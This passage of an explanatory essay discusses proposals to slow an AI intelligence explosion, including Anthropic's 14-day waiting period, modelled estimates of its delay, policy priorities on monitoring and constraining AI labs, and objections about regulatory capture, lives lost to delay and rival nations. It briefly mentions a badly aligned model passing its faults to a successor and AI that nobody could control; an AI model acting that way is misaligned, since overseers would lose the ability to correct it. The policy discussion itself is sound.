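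Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. A leading company can therefore give up some time voluntarily, but the difference between 14 days and 60 shows how little it is willing to give up alone.

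Even the longer wait might not delay superintelligence much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because the company can keep using its previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These figures come from a single model of AI progress, but they are far below the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

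A waiting period could still help by giving evaluators time to examine a new model before it influenced its successor, which matters if a badly aligned model might pass on its faults. This benefit would depend more on what evaluators could find in 60 days than on the total delay.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants AI development to stop completely. He compares it to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei was suggesting a slowdown to 50 km/h, but the 14-day wait made him revise that figure to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of capability. Even if all research stopped during every wait, six waits of 14 days would delay reaching that level by only 84 days.

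### Watching what companies do

Chan and colleagues put visibility first among their three priorities because governments can't slow an intelligence explosion they don't know about. They suggest requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast their models are improving and how they supervise AI systems used internally. Existing reporting rules either cover internal use poorly or don't specify what companies must measure. Independent inspectors might also work inside the companies, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at power plants.

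On its own, this would only let people observe an intelligence explosion. The second priority is to develop ways to steer and constrain one. Governments could limit how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period, require safety measures before research continues, or make companies run automated research on computers cut off from the internet. They could also prepare tools to check whether other countries are keeping an agreement.

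The third priority, adapting to an explosion, would matter most if attempts to constrain one failed. It includes emergency plans and defences against biological attacks. Chan and colleagues also want citizens and civil society to have AI systems good enough to detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI. Such systems would help people keep some say after superintelligence arrived, but not choose whether it is built.

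### Objections to slowing down

Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a powerful company shapes the rules to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can bear much more easily than the many firms that make small custom models. He had described the fears about AI as "becoming a panic" in September, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

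The charge has some merit, since Anthropic would benefit from rules that kept out new competitors. It applies less well to the waiting period. Anthropic's version covers only models that advance the frontier, so a similar law would restrict the leader more than the companies behind it. A law could also exempt small models, although some may be dangerous, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards.

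Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts Amodei's role for a different reason. He agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous and argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable. But he does not think the head of the company winning the race should decide its pace. Chan and colleagues point out that governments could abuse these powers too, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one.

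Delay would also postpone the benefits of superintelligence. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 170,000 people die every day, and if superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, about 2.1 million people would die because of a 126-day delay. To save more lives than that among the 8.2 billion people now alive, the delay would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.025 percentage points. On the same assumption, about 310 million people would die because of a fifty-year ban, so it would have to reduce that chance by nearly four percentage points. Including future generations would strengthen the case for delay, and including AI's other benefits would weaken it.

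The fear that rivals would not stop is harder to answer. Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has suggested that an agreement could begin with only the United States and China. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a joint slowdown would require each country to check how the other was using its data centres, and neither government has agreed to such checks. Still, a country that fears a rival's superintelligence mainly because nobody could control it has good reason to want an agreement, since building its own first would not remove the danger.
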